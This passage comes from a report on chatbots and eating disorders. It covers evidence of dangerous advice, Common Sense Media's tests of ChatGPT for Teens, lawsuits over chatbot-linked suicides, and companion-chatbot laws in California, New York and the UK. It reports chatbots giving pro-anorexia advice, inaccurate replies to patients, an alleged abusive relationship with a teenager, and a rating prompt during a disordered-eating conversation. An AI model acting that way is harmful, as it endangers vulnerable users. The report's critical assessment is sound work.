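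These accounts are a reason for concern, but they can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians mostly see people who are already ill. The illness may also have come before the chatbot use, since someone who is already restricting food may look for a chatbot that will help them restrict.

Kendrin Sonneville, a nutrition researcher at the University of Michigan, told Futurism that the effects of pro-anorexia messages from chatbots were not yet well studied. Sonneville expects harm because older kinds of pro-anorexia content increase the risk of disordered eating, and a chatbot offers more of it in a personal, continuing conversation. This inference is reasonable, although the evidence on older pro-anorexia websites is fairly weak.

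Some evidence suggests that patients trust what chatbots tell them. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) describes a study in which 26 patients spent ten days using a chatbot designed for eating disorders. Many of its replies were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the patients questioned them. The commentary also calls Character.AI the most harmful service, but gives no measurements of harm to support this.

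There is good evidence that chatbots have given dangerous advice, including screenshots, transcripts and, for Tessa, apologies from both organisations. Nobody knows how often such advice changes what people eat or makes an illness worse. Sharp and colleagues want controlled trials in which some participants use a chatbot that doesn't discuss eating disorders. Assigning patients to a harmful chatbot would be unethical, but an operator that had developed a safer version could release it to a random half of its users first and ask both halves to complete a standard questionnaire a few months later.

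### ChatGPT for Teens

Some companies now give younger users a separate version of their product. OpenAI launched one on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), people aged 13 to 17 get it automatically if they state their age or the company's software estimates that they are under 18. It has stricter default protections on subjects including eating disorders. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about some high-risk conversations, and OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders at the launch.

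Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports more than 4,000 test prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The group, which campaigns for children's online safety, rated the product an unacceptable risk, though its findings on eating disorders were more mixed.

Clinicians thought many of the replies were good. In one series of messages from a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT declined to set a minimum for restricted eating and refused to help hide symptoms from a parent. It identified signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. This fits the improvement in OpenAI's own scores for under-18s.

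Referrals were less consistent. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table gives the percentage of replies to those prompts that offered each kind of help.

| Prompts | Help offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 | Crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| All 201 | Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77 | 74 |
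| All 201 | Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |
| Eating disorders | Crisis hotline | 0 | 0 |
| Eating disorders | Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 78 | 83 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis hotline | 88 | 77 |
| Substance use | Crisis hotline | 4 | 58 |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not be the cause. For an eating disorder, a doctor may sometimes be a more useful referral than a general crisis hotline. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one.

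The loss of follow-up questions may matter more for somebody like Ellen. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app prompted the user for an App Store rating.

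The group's most publicised finding was that its tests triggered no parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. OpenAI told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers had not waited long enough. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than the required three hours, but it did not say how many.

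Four alerts did arrive during weeks of other testing. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious message. The other two came after the launch, within the hour, and one of them concerned disordered eating. The group concludes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations, but the accounts that received them had also been linked for longer. The tests support the claim that a parent can't rely on an alert, but they don't establish why.

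Age estimation also failed in these tests. Testers registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle-school homework. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version, though a longer trial might have had a different result. For now, a child who lies about their age at registration may never get the stricter protections. According to The Journal, the campaign group Fairplay objects that even in the teen version, parents must turn on some important safeguards, such as limits on long-term memory.

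Common Sense Media acknowledges that industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, funds part of its institute's work. It also did not measure how often its graders agreed, which is a weakness given how much clinicians differ in judging such replies.

### The main lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot drew her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide, as PBS reported. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

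The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT played a role in his death, according to HealthDay, and OpenAI has denied responsibility. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks of chatbots for children the same year. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

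Neither the Setzer nor the Raine case is about an eating disorder. A family that sued over one would find causation difficult to prove, since these illnesses usually develop over months or years and a chatbot would be one influence among many. Saved conversations could show what the chatbot advised, but they would be much weaker evidence of what the person would have done without it.

### Laws in California, New York and the UK

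California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. The UK has a wider law on online services. The table compares their scope.

| Law | Covers | Leaves out | Names eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help; some video game bots and voice assistants | No |
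| New York companion law | Chatbots that simulate a sustained, personal relationship | Systems used only for customer service or internal work, or mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | No |
| UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | Services where users share content, and search services | Chatbots that neither share users' content nor search the web | Yes |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation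 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals double, more of its users may be in distress, or it may have gained users or lowered the threshold on its filter. An earlier draft of the law would have been more informative. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, that draft required operators to track how often suicidal thoughts came up and to have outside auditors check their systems, but the final law doesn't include either requirement.

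New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

It is uncertain whether either law applies to disordered eating. New York's law defines self-harm to include all forms of intentional self-injury but doesn't define an "expression" of it, according to Mondaq, and California's defines neither term. A lawyer could argue that deliberate starvation is self-injury. But a user who writes that they are proud of skipping lunch has not expressed a wish to injure themselves, and a filter built to meet the minimum requirement would probably not flag the message.

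It is also unclear which products the laws cover. Character.AI's characters easily fit both definitions. ChatGPT is a harder case, but California's definition depends partly on what a system can do, so it may cover a general assistant that remembers its users. A clinic's nutrition chatbot that only answers questions is probably outside both laws, and Tessa might have been too.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services where users share content must prevent children from encountering it, while search services must minimise the risk that they do. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that the Act covers chatbots that users create and make available to others. The coaches on Character.AI are chatbots of this kind. When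 the Act passed, these duties did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that doesn't search the web.

The UK government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules would cover encouraging serious self-harm, which is a crime in the UK. They might not cover a chatbot that praised a teenager for skipping meals, because promoting an eating disorder is not a crime in itself.
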